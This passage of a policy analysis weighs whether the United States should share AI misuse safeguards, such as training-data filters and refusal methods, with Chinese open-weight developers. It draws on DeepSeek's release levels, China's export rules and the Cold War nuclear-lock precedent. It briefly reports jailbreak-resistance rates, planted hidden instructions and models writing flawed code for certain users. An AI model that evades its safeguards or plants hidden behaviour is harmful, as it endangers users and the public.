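The attacker would also have had access to a better model soon. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in the weeks after its July release, and K3 beat GLM-5.2 at building exploits, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even a perfect safeguard on GLM-5.2 would have kept that level of skill from attackers for only a month or two.

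Lags like these suggest thinking of safeguards as a way to delay misuse until defenders are ready. Suppose defenders need 24 months to protect themselves against a new AI-enabled attack method, and harm occurs at a steady rate until then. If closed models gain the ability first and unguarded open models gain it 5.5 months later, the closed models' safeguards prevent at most 5.5/24, or about 23 percent, of the harm. If shared research kept the ability out of open models for another six months, it would prevent a further 25 percent of the total. If defenders needed only 12 months, the same six-month delay would prevent 50 percent.

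The delay affects only misuse that needs new abilities. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are already on computers around the world, and later safeguards won't remove them. An attacker who can do what they want with those models doesn't need the next one, so r is 1 for that attacker.

Some Chinese developers already judge their releases by what else is available. Moonshot said that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek went further in a policy that it published on December 3, 2026. As the Russian business magazine Inc. describes it, the company sorts each new model into one of three levels in each area of risk:

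| DeepSeek's level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open models, below the best closed ones | Further assessment and approval by an ethics committee, possibly a staged release |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Proof of a sufficient safety margin, otherwise DeepSeek may delay, replace or restrict the model |

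This is weakest-link reasoning that puts the responsibility on the leader, because a developer that publishes a model worse than what people can already download adds little danger. But the levels depend on what competitors have released. When American companies release a better closed model, the L2 range rises, and DeepSeek can publish weights that would have been L3 a few months earlier. A policy like this would keep open models some months behind closed ones, roughly where they are now, without limiting what they may be able to do.

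### What Chinese regulators have done

Only the adoption that sharing causes counts toward a, so whatever China would do anyway reduces it. If China's developers would adopt a shared method with probability 0.9, but would have built something equally good themselves with probability 0.7, a is 0.2. With s and r as in the first example, f falls from 0.12 to 0.04.

On September 14, 2026, China released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies AI risks and recommends ways to manage them. The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was improving its rules to prevent AI misuse, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

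TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, organised 26 research institutes, universities and companies to draft the framework. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, reports that the drafters added five grades of risk and much more detail on AI agents. They want every agent to have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and a person to approve its high-risk actions.

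But the framework is only guidance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China. Publishing weights may not count as offering a service. So Chinese law is weakest for models whose weights are published, and most safeguards don't survive publication.

A month later, on October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI. The proposal would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and require licences to export AI tools that find software flaws.

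It also wants to license the core technology of the strongest models. A model would qualify in any of three ways, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times as many as the largest Chinese models had used by October
- it has at least two trillion parameters, as four Chinese models already did
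- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

Exporters had to register their exports from the day of the announcement, before the rules were final. The rules would not cover weights that were already public.

The ministry's spokesperson justified the proposed export controls partly by saying that non-state actors who got hold of such technology could threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity", according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. This is close to the argument for sharing safeguards, and it comes from the rival's own government. But the same announcement covers chip designs, and ChinaTalk reads much of it as protection for intellectual property. The ministry also promised automatic licences for exports that involve open-source development, which suggests that it wants to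 know about weight releases more than to stop them.

The proposal would control who gets a model abroad without requiring developers to make the model safer. They would still have a reason to, since a model that can't write malware is easier to export. The top-ten rule might discourage safety work in a few cases. ChinaTalk notes that a high ranking on any single measure could bring a model under the controls. Safety is one of the measures, so a developer could in theory need a licence because its model was unusually safe.

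### Whether China's developers need help

As Ding and Anderson reported, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker hacking abilities after the draft export ban. Alibaba also kept its latest Qwen model's weights private, which makes filters and account monitoring useful again and raises s for the safeguards that a download would defeat.

These measures may show that the rival is solving the problem without help, in which case *a* is small and sharing would achieve little. Or they may show that Chinese developers want better safeguards and would gladly use any they received.

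The timing mostly suggests that China acts unaided. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft. A model of that size takes longer than a week to train, so Moonshot must have started filtering its data before the draft came out, though officials may have warned it about the proposal. DeepSeek's change is more striking. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the company for releasing its V3.2 model without publishing any safety tests. A year later, DeepSeek had committed to testing any model it considers publishing without the protections of its own service, as an outsider would run it. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that approving a model for the company's website won't count as approving it for download.

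Some Chinese institutions also have the skills to measure these risks. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, for example, keeps updating a long technical analysis of frontier risks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (most recently Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

China's government could do more if it chose to. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argued in August that Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights and evidently hadn't found the risk of the recent releases unacceptable. He wrote that openness brings China benefits such as users abroad and goodwill towards its technology, but thought that cyber threats to Chinese interests might eventually outweigh them. In July, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego had told the South China Morning Post that China might come to find its strongest models too dangerous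 to publish (Shen, 2026). The draft export rules and DeepSeek's policy came within five months of that forecast, and American sharing of safeguards doesn't seem to have prompted either.

The first argument for the other reading is that current safeguards leave large gaps. Filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score by only about a tenth. The three companies' cuts concern hacking, while the largest gap CAISI found was in biology, and Tencent's chief scientist expects dangerous biological ability to arrive soon. Evaluation is also limited. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the testing practices they propose, and most met none. Their review covers open-weight models generally, so the lack of testing isn't only a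 Chinese problem.

Chinese attempts at refusal training also leave room for improvement. In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University released a "safe" version of DeepSeek R1. It blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of harmful request but resisted only a little over 40 percent of jailbreaks (Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*). Its refusal training included politically sensitive content. An American laboratory that shared its refusal methods would have to expect the recipient to use them for censorship too.

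Chinese developers seem willing to learn from outsiders. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek said that the limits in its new policy rest mainly on expert judgment about frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion. But this also shows how much knowledge crosses borders without any government deciding to share it. Chinese researchers can read O'Brien's experiment as easily as American ones can, so a government would add almost nothing by sharing published methods. It could still add unpublished material, such as a tested filter, the examples behind it, or advice on what went wrong in earlier attempts.

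Distrust would lower *a* further. OhmyNews reports that China's framework lists supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls among the safety risks of AI itself. A Chinese laboratory might also suspect that a filter from an American laboratory hides a back door, the reverse of a risk that Bucknall and colleagues raise. Zhao thinks Beijing will assess both the safety benefits and the competitive consequences of any proposal that also aims to preserve American leadership.

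For hacking, the evidence better supports the view that Chinese developers would improve their safeguards without outside help, since they have acted quickly and their own government has given them a reason to continue. For biology, the question is open. DeepSeek's policy covers chemical and biological threats, which shows interest, but nobody has yet published a biological equivalent of Moonshot's comparison.

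### How f differs between safeguards

A single value of f for all safeguards research would hide large differences. The values below are rough judgments that start from the evidence above, and another reader could reasonably choose others.

| What the sharing state passes on | a | s | r | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter, to a developer that publishes its weights | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
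| Misuse filter, to a developer that keeps its weights private | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Filter for hacking material in training data | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Filter for biological weapons material in training data | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The misuse filter works much better when the weights are private, but people it refuses can turn to an open model, so r is higher. The filter for hacking material has a low s because of Moonshot's result and a low a because Moonshot built one itself. The biological filter does best on all three, though its r would be lower if open models were not already in circulation.

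These estimates are very uncertain. For the biological filter, an optimist who set a at 0.7, s at 0.8 and r at 0.3 would get 0.39. A pessimist who expected AI agents to make retraining easy soon, and so set s at 0.2 but kept the table's other values, would get 0.05.

The sharing state could easily narrow the range because it can download the rival's open-weight models. If it shared a biological data filter, it could test whether the next Chinese model knew less about dangerous pathogens than its general ability would predict, and then measure how much retraining it took to restore that knowledge. These tests would help a good deal in estimating s. They would help less in estimating a, since a Chinese developer might have filtered the data anyway, though a government could compare the developers that received the filter with those that didn't.

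## What better safeguards are worth to the rival's sales

The best safeguard in the previous section's estimates, a biological data filter, would avert only about 15 percent of the harm. Sharing it can still make sense if the fourth premise is true and the rival gains very little from it.

People who doubt the premise argue that if official tests show a Chinese model helps criminals, companies have a reason to avoid it and governments have a reason to ban it. American officials, including Lutnick, cite such tests to promote American AI, and better Chinese safeguards would take that argument away from them. Chinese developers would then win more customers, and programmers would build more of their tools around Chinese models, giving Chinese companies more say over technical standards. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that open models strengthen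 China's industry by making AI cheap to use in factories, logistics networks and robots.

A lost market can also be hard to win back. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, compares Chinese models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and removing it later took years and billions of dollars.

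But the comparison also counts against the objection, because the carriers bought the equipment despite an official warning. If security warnings barely reduce sales of a cheap product, fixing the problem behind the warnings may not increase sales much.

### Why governments ban Chinese models

DeepSeek is the Chinese developer that governments have restricted most. In early 2025, NASA told staff not to use DeepSeek's products with agency data or on government devices. The US House of Representatives barred them from official phones and computers because attackers were using DeepSeek to deliver malicious software, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). By January 2026, seven countries had banned DeepSeek (Alvaro, *The scale of Chinese AI tools in the workforce revealed*, 2026).

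In July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order, which became public in October, also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Contractors that find such a product in their government work must report it within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

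IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists the department's reasons for the order. DeepSeek has servers in China, where the law gives the state extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, and it collects personal information when people open accounts. The models may contain malware, and researchers found critical flaws in the iPhone app. These reasons all concern harm to the user, so teaching the models to refuse every question about nerve gas would not address any of them.

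The government's buying rules have a similar focus. In September 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, issued a contract clause on language models. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes requirements to protect government data, report incidents and check suppliers.

The two House committees want to go further and ban all models developed in China from federal systems and federal contract work, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That rule would exclude a Chinese model no matter how good its safeguards were. China's foreign ministry responded to the DeepSeek order by accusing the United States of overstretching the concept of national security (Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*). If Beijing is right that the motive is political, better safeguards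 would do even less to reopen the market.

Safeguards matter more to sales when the government tries to persuade buyers to avoid a product than when it bans the product. A bill before Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The campaign would have fewer risks to publicise if Chinese models refused more dangerous requests. The administration has also considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage that use (Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*). A company might find the disclosure less embarrassing if the model had a good safety record.

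### What companies say they want

In Artificial Analysis' *AI Adoption Survey* (2025), 55 percent of 574 respondents said they would use a Chinese model if it was hosted outside China. Jiang (2025), in *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, gives the regional results, with 71 percent of American respondents and 87 percent of those in the European Union open to Chinese models, though more than half in the two regions insisted on hosting outside China. Customers can usually arrange that for an open-weight model, so these buyers' biggest condition has little to do with how the model was trained.

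In the same survey, at least half the organisations named the models' intelligence, reliability and cost among the main difficulties of using AI. Better resistance to hijacking might count as reliability, but refusing to help a poisoner wouldn't.

Other surveys give the objection more support. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* and found that over a third preferred closed models, partly for data security. The three work for an investor in OpenAI, so they have an interest in the result. According to ITPro, the economist Frank Nagle found that developers typically choose closed models even when an open one is better and cheaper. He attributed this partly to the cost of switching, brand trust and "perceived safety". Good results on jailbreak tests could well improve a buyer's impression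 of safety, whatever the tests measured.

Distrust of China may be harder to change. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First, clear majorities in 11 countries thought China was ahead of the United States on AI, but The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that respondents didn't trust China. Cursor, an American coding platform whose model Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Its new owner, SpaceX, develops the competing Grok models, so Cursor may also have had a commercial reason.

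### Why buyers choose Chinese open models

According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Chinese open models "win today largely on price". Any company with servers can host an open-weight model, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

Most of the price data show that Chinese models are cheaper than American ones. A data specialist at OpenRouter told Quartz (2026) that Chinese open models are 60 to 90 percent cheaper than the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in the RAND study *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, put the cost of Chinese models at one-sixth to one-quarter that of American rivals. NIST reported in 2025, however, that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best to reach similar performance. A model with a lower price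 per token can cost more per task if it needs many more tokens to finish the same job.

Price isn't the only reason companies and developers choose open models. Airbnb's chief executive called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*), and the company told the House committees that open-weight models gave it "full flexibility" (Uren 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). In a survey by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 30 percent of developers who chose open models gave cost as the main reason and 28 percent gave privacy (Shrivastava 2026, *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*).

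Those answers explain why buyers prefer open models to closed ones. Buyers who want an open model often pick a Chinese one because there are few good American ones, a shortage that the House committees and the Manhattan Institute both identify. When a strong American open model appears, developers use it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) compared models' downloads with a target for their size. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model reached roughly 17 to 20 times its target, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. The gpt-oss model's stronger refusals don't appear to have put developers off, though OpenAI's name may have helped.

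### Where the 70 percent figure comes from

The Trivium China Podcast says that roughly 70 percent of derivative models (those made by adapting another model) on Hugging Face now build on Chinese base models. If the figure covered all derivatives, it would suggest that Chinese companies already supply most of the models that other developers build on.

The number seems to come from Lambert and Brand, but they measured something narrower. They counted new derivatives each month, and the Chinese share rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. They tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and left out derivatives with five downloads or fewer and copies repackaged to run on personal computers. A Stanford analysis found a similar share, 63 percent of new adapted models, for September 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight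 AI development during 2025*.

China's share of all derivatives ever made is probably below 70 percent. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. The report puts Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, so Meta has about 58,000 and Qwen has about 52 percent of the three families' total. For China's share of all derivatives to reach 70 percent, the other Chinese families would together need more than Qwen has.

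Derivatives are also a poor guide to sales. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Alibaba earns nothing when a student downloads and adapts a small Qwen model, but it may gain a programmer who knows its models and recommends them later, which is the kind of influence the House committees worry about.

### Whether bad test results cost customers

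CAISI published DeepSeek's poor jailbreak results at the end of September 2025. If buyers cared much about refusals, Chinese models should have had trouble gaining customers over the following year.

Chinese models gained many customers. They had 4.5 percent of token traffic on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, according to Quartz. From February 8, 2026, American companies sent more than 30 percent of their tokens to Chinese models every week, and the share peaked at 46 percent. By August, 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, Uren reports.

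This comparison has no control group, and Chinese models also improved during the year, so they might have spread even faster with better refusal scores. OpenRouter's customers are probably less cautious than banks or hospitals. But poor refusal scores must have deterred customers far less than price and performance attracted them.

The case of GLM-5.2 could support the objection. A manager at Vercel, which hosts web applications, told Quartz that the model had spread faster than any other Vercel tracked in 2026. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 might also have stronger safeguards than other Chinese open models, but its capability is enough to explain its spread.

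Price explains less about which service ordinary chatbot users choose, since most use free versions. Wang and Siler-Evans found that American services had about 93 percent of visits to the websites of major chatbots in August 2025. Chinese services did better in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China. The rival has more room to grow among ordinary chatbot users than among programmers, and ordinary users may care more about trust, but they seem unlikely to compare jailbreak rates before they open an account.

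### What a larger share would earn

Open models earn a much smaller share of revenue than their share of use. Between May and September 2025, according to Shrivastava, they handled about a fifth of the activity on the platform Mozilla studied and earned about 4 percent of the revenue. By those figures, closed models earned about six times as much as open models for the same amount of activity.

Suppose better safeguards moved one percentage point of activity from American closed models to Chinese open ones. American developers would lose 1.2 percent of total revenue, and companies hosting the Chinese models, including American ones such as Amazon, would gain 0.2 percent. In the earlier worked example, the rival earned 3 units and the sharing state lost 2. At these prices, by contrast, the sharing state loses more than the rival earns, so the commercial cost mainly reduces its own payoff,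 and even a government with k = 0 has to take it seriously.

One year's revenue understates the gain if customers stay for years. Wang, Kahl and Xu report that the cost of switching between models is rising, so a customer the rival wins this year may still be paying five years from now. But the same cost keeps American developers' existing customers from leaving, and a Chinese model's improved refusal of harmful requests seems a weak reason to rebuild a working system.

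### Which safeguards customers would pay for

Buyers have good reasons to want protection from insecure models. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. According to the Manhattan Institute, Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, reported in June 2026 that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told the user worked for that government. Users also can't easily check a downloaded model for hidden instructions planted during training. A filter for weapons questions would not fix these problems.

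Resistance to hijacking is worth more to the buyer, but it is only one of several protections, and large customers add their own. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted and relies on "overlapping guardrails". A buyer that has already paid for its own guardrails will pay a smaller premium for a model that needs fewer of them. The rival has also closed part of the gap on its own, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed.

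A developer can lose customers by refusing dangerous requests, as American developers did when Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks struggle to get special access to closed models and that open models give them another option. In July 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee said it was examining whether cyber defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones. A Chinese developer that refused hacking requests as strictly as American developers do would lose some of the customers it had gained because of American refusals.

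Few paying customers need help with dangerous pathogens, so biological safeguards annoy fewer people and sell fewer subscriptions than other safeguards do.

The rival gains commercially from avoiding a disaster. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that misuse of its models will cause a catastrophe that costs its developers 100 units of sales. A safeguard that prevents 15 percent of such catastrophes is worth 0.3 units to them. Trivium's head of technology research, Kendra Schaefer, thinks a major security incident is the one thing that could change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases, so a disaster might cost the developers much more. But the rival gets this gain only because outsiders are safer, so if the gain is large, the sharing state also benefits greatly.

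### When one method protects both

Protecting outsiders and protecting customers are harder to separate when one method can do both. Suppose an American laboratory has a general system for building filters. Staff describe what to block, the system generates thousands of examples, and a small model learns to recognise them without too many false alarms. The laboratory can use it to block questions about nerve agents. A Chinese laboratory could use the same system to catch hidden instructions in emails or stop a customer service agent from revealing personal data, and companies would pay for both.

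The sharing state could hand over the finished nerve agent filter and keep the system that built it. The filter does only one job, so it has little commercial value. To improve it or adapt it to a new model, the rival would want either the system, which is commercially valuable, or the examples, which are dangerous to hand over. A sharing state that wants to keep both would have to make those updates itself, which would also give it a reason to keep talking to the rival.

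The same problem is more serious with adversarial training. It probably improves resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking together, so no one can share the jailbreak resistance that protects outsiders without also sharing the hijacking resistance.

### What the rival saves

A shared method also saves the rival the cost of developing its own. This saving is largest when the rival would probably have developed one anyway, which is also when sharing adds the least protection. In the previous section's example, a developer would adopt a shared method with probability 0.9 but would have built an equally good one on its own with probability 0.7. If building it costs 1 unit, sharing saves the developer 0.7 units on average and adds a safeguard only 20 percent of the time. If the chance of building it were 0.1, sharing would save 0.1 units on average and add a safeguard 80 percent of the time.

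Moonshot built its own filter for hacking material, so getting an American one would mostly have saved it money. A shared biological filter seems less likely to replace work that Chinese developers would have done anyway. Either way, the saving is presumably small next to the cost of training a leading model, though a company could spend it making its models more capable.

A misuse filter also costs money to run, and that cost is a larger share of the price of a cheap product. If a filter adds 10 cents to the cost of processing a million tokens, that is 1 percent of a $10 price and 10 percent of a $1 price. A developer that competes on price might accept the filter and then switch it off.

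### Refusal methods and censorship

Some people would refuse to share even a safeguard with no commercial value, because a method that teaches a model to refuse questions about bombs can also teach it to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The worry is reasonable, since Huawei's "safe" version of DeepSeek R1 was trained to refuse both kinds of content.

China already censors its models without American help. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, and the Manhattan Institute notes that this happened even in English and with downloaded weights. Sharing safeguards would therefore help Chinese developers only where they are still weak, in resisting people who disguise their questions.

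Suppose one in ten users who ask about a banned subject disguise the question with a jailbreak, and the model, roughly like Huawei's, blocks 98 percent of plain questions and 40 percent of disguised ones. About 7.8 percent of the questions would get an answer. If American methods helped the model block 92 percent of disguised questions, only 2.6 percent would. Most users would notice no difference, but people using jailbreaks to get round the censor would lose most of their access.

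So the censorship objection applies strongly to sharing a better general method of refusal, but only weakly to sharing a list of dangerous pathogens to leave out of training data. It also differs from the worry about sales, because censorship probably makes Chinese models less attractive abroad, and the people it harms most live in China. A sharing state that cares about those people should count that harm in its own payoff, as it would count harm to third parties.

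### How large the gain is for each safeguard

The judgments in this table are rough and cover only what sharing adds to what Chinese developers could do already.

| What the sharing state passes on | Mainly protects | Gain to the rival's sales | Help with censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for biological weapons material in training data | Outsiders | Very small | Almost none |
| Finished misuse filter for weapons questions | Outsiders | Very small, or negative after running costs | Almost none |
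| Filter for hacking material in training data | Outsiders | Small, and possibly negative among security researchers | Almost none |
| General system for building filters | Both | Moderate | Some |
| Better adversarial training | Both | Moderate to large | Considerable |
| Defence against hijacking | Customers | Moderate to large | Little |

China's proposed export rules could raise the value of the hacking filter. The biological filter is the best candidate for sharing because it had the highest estimate of f and has almost no commercial value. The fourth premise looks sound for that filter but could easily be false for adversarial training.

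The ranking is more reliable than the sizes. The surveys above don't show how many buyers would switch to a Chinese model if it refused more dangerous requests, which is the number a government would most want. Their questions are mostly about "trust" or "safety", and a buyer who chooses either could be thinking of stolen data, a hijacked agent, the Chinese state or a chatbot that explains how to make poison. Much of the use is also missing from OpenRouter's figures, which don't include companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

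A government could learn more about how safeguards affect sales without sharing anything. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released with weaker hacking skills than it would otherwise have had, so its sales to programmers and security companies over the next few months should give some idea of what a misuse safeguard costs or earns its developer. A survey could also ask buyers how much more they would pay for a model if it had a much better record of refusing weapons questions, and how much more if it instead had a much better record against hijacking.

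## What the United States shared of its nuclear weapon locks

Sharing a filter that keeps weapons biology out of AI training data would cost a state very little in sales, but many officials would still resist giving a rival anything. Advocates of sharing often cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union how to lock nuclear weapons.

The lock, called a permissive action link, stops anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Soldiers can guard the weapon, move it and mount it on an aircraft, but the national leadership withholds the code until it decides to use the weapon. The locks guard against thieves and against an officer who decides to start a war on his own. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, starting with weapons stationed in Europe.

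American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks because a Soviet officer who fired without permission would probably have hit the United States or one of its allies. The Americans might then have fired back before learning that nobody in Moscow had ordered the attack. Bucknall and colleagues cite the sharing as self-interested for this reason.

If a lock reduces expected harm to both sides equally, sharing it gives neither an advantage over the other. So even a government that worried intensely about its rival would share the lock, as long as it also cared a little about its own survival.

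### Four decisions about sharing

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines four American decisions about whether to share methods for keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure, including the locks. He asks why the United States shared them in some cases and withheld them in others.

| Recipient | Years | Methods | Trust between engineers | Outcome |
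|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | basic | hardly needed | shared |
| China | 1990–99 | complex | too little | withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | complex | too little | withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | complex | enough | shared |

Ding found that American officials thought the benefits of sharing outweighed the drawbacks in all four cases, including the two in which the United States refused to share.

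His own explanation starts with the complexity of the methods. A conversation or a short document is enough to explain the basic idea of a lock, and a competent weapons engineer can then build one without further help. More advanced locks sit deep inside the warhead and work with its other parts. Fitting one takes tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and can't fully write down, such as an engineer's sense of which component will fail after ten years in storage. Passing on this knowledge requires engineers from both countries to work together for a long time.

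States that discuss warhead locks also have to trust each other, because neither side can explain how it locks a warhead without revealing something about how it built the warhead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, draws the same lesson for AI from Ding's work.

Russian and American scientists worked together in the 1990s on storing and monitoring nuclear material. They agreed on security rules in advance and mostly shared procedures and general techniques, which limited what either side could learn about the other's designs.

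China had contact with American scientists too. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, recalls that cooperation in nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety followed the political opening of the early 1970s, and that China was "eager to learn". But two decades of civilian contact didn't lead to sharing complex methods for weapons. Exchanges between the weapons laboratories began only in 1994 and ended in 1999, the year the congressional Cox Report accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets.

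### How far four cases can go

Four cases are too few to rule out explanations other than trust. The United States shared with the Soviet Union and Russia, which had thousands of warheads, and refused China and Pakistan, which had far fewer. Arsenal size therefore predicts all four outcomes as well as trust does. Ding's finding that officials saw a net benefit in every case weakens this explanation but does not rule it out, because a large benefit may push a proposal through a reluctant bureaucracy where a small one would stall.

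The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises Russia and China as nuclear weapon states but not Pakistan, and it forbids the United States to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. A cautious lawyer could therefore object to giving Pakistan a lock for reasons largely separate from any technical concerns.

The cases also explain why the United States shared, but they don't show what the sharing achieved. Nobody can count how many unauthorised launches it prevented, if any, or say with confidence how many Soviet locks were influenced by American advice. The precedent is therefore much more relevant to the fourth premise than to f, the prevented share.

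Even so, the two refusals should worry advocates of sharing AI safeguards, who usually try to persuade governments that sharing is worthwhile. If Ding is right, officials in the 1990s already believed that sharing with China was worthwhile, and the transfer still didn't happen.

### Objections to sharing the locks

Ding also records arguments that officials and others made against sharing. One was that help with locks encourages proliferation, because a country that expects such help has one less reason not to build nuclear weapons, and because the help looks like approval. This objection is weaker for AI, since no treaty bars countries from building language models and so sharing safeguards can't undermine one. But shared safeguards could make publishing the weights of very capable models look more respectable, so a government that hopes to discourage this would have to be careful about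 what it seemed to endorse.

Another objection was the risk of political backlash at home. The Cox Report shows how quickly public opinion can turn against exchanges with a rival's laboratories. An American official who approved sharing a biological misuse filter with DeepSeek today would face congressional committees that want every Chinese model out of federal systems. The official would have to justify the decision by the attacks it prevented, which nobody can see.

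Recipients feared that a rival's lock might contain a hidden weakness that would let its maker disable their weapons in a war. Sharing a basic design avoids most of this risk, because the recipient builds the lock and knows what is in it. The same should hold for AI. A Chinese laboratory can check every line of a list of pathogens to leave out of training data, but it can't easily inspect a trained filter, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers. The stakes are lower than with warheads, since a flawed filter would probably do no worse than let some dangerous questions through or send users' messages to the wrong place.

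### A rival that feels safer

One objection to sharing locks is that a rival with safer weapons may take more risks with them. A leader who knows that no colonel can fire without a code may be more willing to move weapons closer to the front or keep more of them on alert. The lock lowers the chance that any one weapon goes off without permission, but more weapons could be in dangerous places.

The better a safeguard is, the more extra risk-taking is needed to cancel its benefit. If it stops a share s of incidents, the total returns to its original level when the rival multiplies its exposure by 1/(1 − s). For a lock that stops 90 percent of incidents, that means ten times the exposure. A safeguard that stops 10 percent, roughly what Moonshot's test suggests for its filter on hacking material, loses all its value if people use the model for hacking about 11 percent more. Sharing a weak safeguard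 is therefore dangerous if it inspires much confidence.

For an AI developer, the risky step is publishing weights. DeepSeek's new policy requires proof of a sufficient safety margin before it publishes a model that matches the best closed ones, and a good data filter from an American laboratory might help provide that proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would enable 100 units of harm if DeepSeek published it unfiltered and 20 if DeepSeek kept it on its own servers, where it can watch its users. A filter that stops 60 percent of the harm from publication leaves 40 units. Sharing the filter therefore prevents 60 units of harm if DeepSeek would have published anyway, but adds 20 if the filter persuades DeepSeek to publish a model it would otherwise have kept private.

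Let p be the chance that DeepSeek would have published without the filter, and suppose that it certainly will with the filter. Sharing then reduces the expected harm only if 60p is greater than 20(1 − p), that is, if p is above one quarter.

The objection that a shared filter could tempt companies into riskier releases has grown stronger. In 2025, Chinese companies published nearly everything, so a filter could hardly tempt them into more risk. Alibaba has since decided to keep its latest Qwen weights private, and DeepSeek's policy also shows some caution, which a filter could now weaken. A state that shares its filter could ask for a promise not to relax release decisions in return. It would struggle to prove that a company had broken that promise, because outsiders can't see what the company would have done without the filter.

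### Proposals for an AI equivalent

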